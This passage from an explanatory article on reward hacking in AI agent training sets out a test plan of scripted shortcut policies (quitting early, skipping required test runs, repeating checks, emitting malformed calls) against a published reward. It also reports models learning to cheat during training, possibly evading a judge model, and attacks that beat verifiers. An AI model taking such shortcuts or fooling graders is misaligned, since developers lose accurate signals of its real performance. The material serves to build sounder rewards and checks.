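The researchers also tried dropping the flagged attempts, as Cursor did with Composer's broken calls, instead of penalising them. Even with a perfect detector, 0.9% of responses were cheats by the end, compared with almost none under the penalty. With the judge model, the model being trained learned to cheat in two of three runs. In one of them, the judge eventually flagged nearly every attempt, so the few cheats it missed made up almost all of the remaining training data. Responses had also grown longer, and the judge was less accurate on long responses, so the model may have learned to evade it.

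### A test plan for the three shortcuts

The table shows a test plan for Laguna's published reward on a repair task whose instructions require a test run. It again assumes a minimum of five tool calls and ignores the small penalties for individual failed steps. The "honest average" is the model's mean score on real attempts in training.

| Scripted policy | Score to require | Score under Laguna's rules |
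|---|---|---|
| Do nothing: submit the untouched program immediately | Below the honest average | −0.1 |
| Quit early: read five files, then submit the untouched program | Below the honest average | 0 |
| Skip one step: repair the bug without running the tests | Below 1 | 1 |
| Repeat a check: run one test ten times, then submit the untouched program | No more than quitting early | 0 |
| All malformed: emit broken calls until the limit | No more than an honest failure | −0.1 |
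| Honest repair of ordinary length | 1 | 1 |
| Honest repair in three calls, including a test run | 1 | −0.1 |
| Honest repair after one broken call that the agent corrects | Close to 1 | Probably 1 |

Laguna's rules fail in two rows of the table. A repair without a test run earns full reward, and a short, legitimate repair scores lower than a failed one. Replacing the minimum number of tool calls with a required test run after the last edit would fix both problems.

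Each policy needs some variations:

- For early quitting, the developer should stop an honest script at several points, including just before the end, where partial credit is highest.
- For skipped prerequisites, each required step needs its own script that leaves out only that step.
- For repeated checks, the score shouldn't rise between one run of the test and twenty.
- For malformed actions, some scripts should end with a valid call, because a penalty that covers only the last turn would miss the earlier errors.

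The honest scripts should include legitimate behaviour that resembles each shortcut, to check that the defences don't penalise it. One script should stop and correctly report that the task is impossible, and it should score higher than one that exits without explanation. Another should reach the right result by a route that the reference solution doesn't use. A third should first reproduce the bug by running a failing test, which the environment might wrongly count as a tool error.

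The developer should also put the scores into the training algorithm's baseline formula, along with the scores from a group of real attempts. This would reveal, for example, a penalty that looks large but almost disappears after normalisation.

### What a fixed list can't rule out

A list of scripted cheats covers only what its author thought of. After writing the first cheats, Ghosh used trial runs and hostile review to find others that could get through, including fake test results, code that could search for the hidden test cases and a disguised copy of a secret. The trial runs also showed that some honest work scored 0. Ghosh fixed these faults and added scripts or tests for them, but acknowledges that one known special case in the library task would still pass.

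Zeng and colleagues measured how much a fixed list of attacks can miss. In one comparison, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and made a single repair, which had to pass the same three tests. With the verifier's code visible, 83.3% of Claude Opus 5's attacks still succeeded, compared with 63.1% after repeated rounds of attack and repair. In one software task, the attacking model switched methods after each repair in the repeated rounds, and the single repair had left one of those methods open.

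Good behaviour from a capable model also provides only limited reassurance. Ghosh reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcuts that the graders would have rewarded in 127 episodes across eight tasks. If such shortcuts occurred in 0.09% of attempts, Qwen3-4B's starting rate, there would be about an 89% chance of seeing none in 127 episodes. But the Qwen3-4B runs used 256 attempts per training step, so at that rate a shortcut would occur roughly once every four steps, and training could reinforce it each time it earned a reward.

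Developers therefore need to keep measuring the true outcome after training starts, at least on a sample of episodes. If a shortcut appears in 2% of episodes, a random sample of 200 has about a 98% chance of including at least one episode with the shortcut. The check must also be able to recognise the shortcut, for instance by using tests that the agent never sees. Developers should keep the check's results out of the reward, because a model that trains on them can learn to exploit the check's mistakes.
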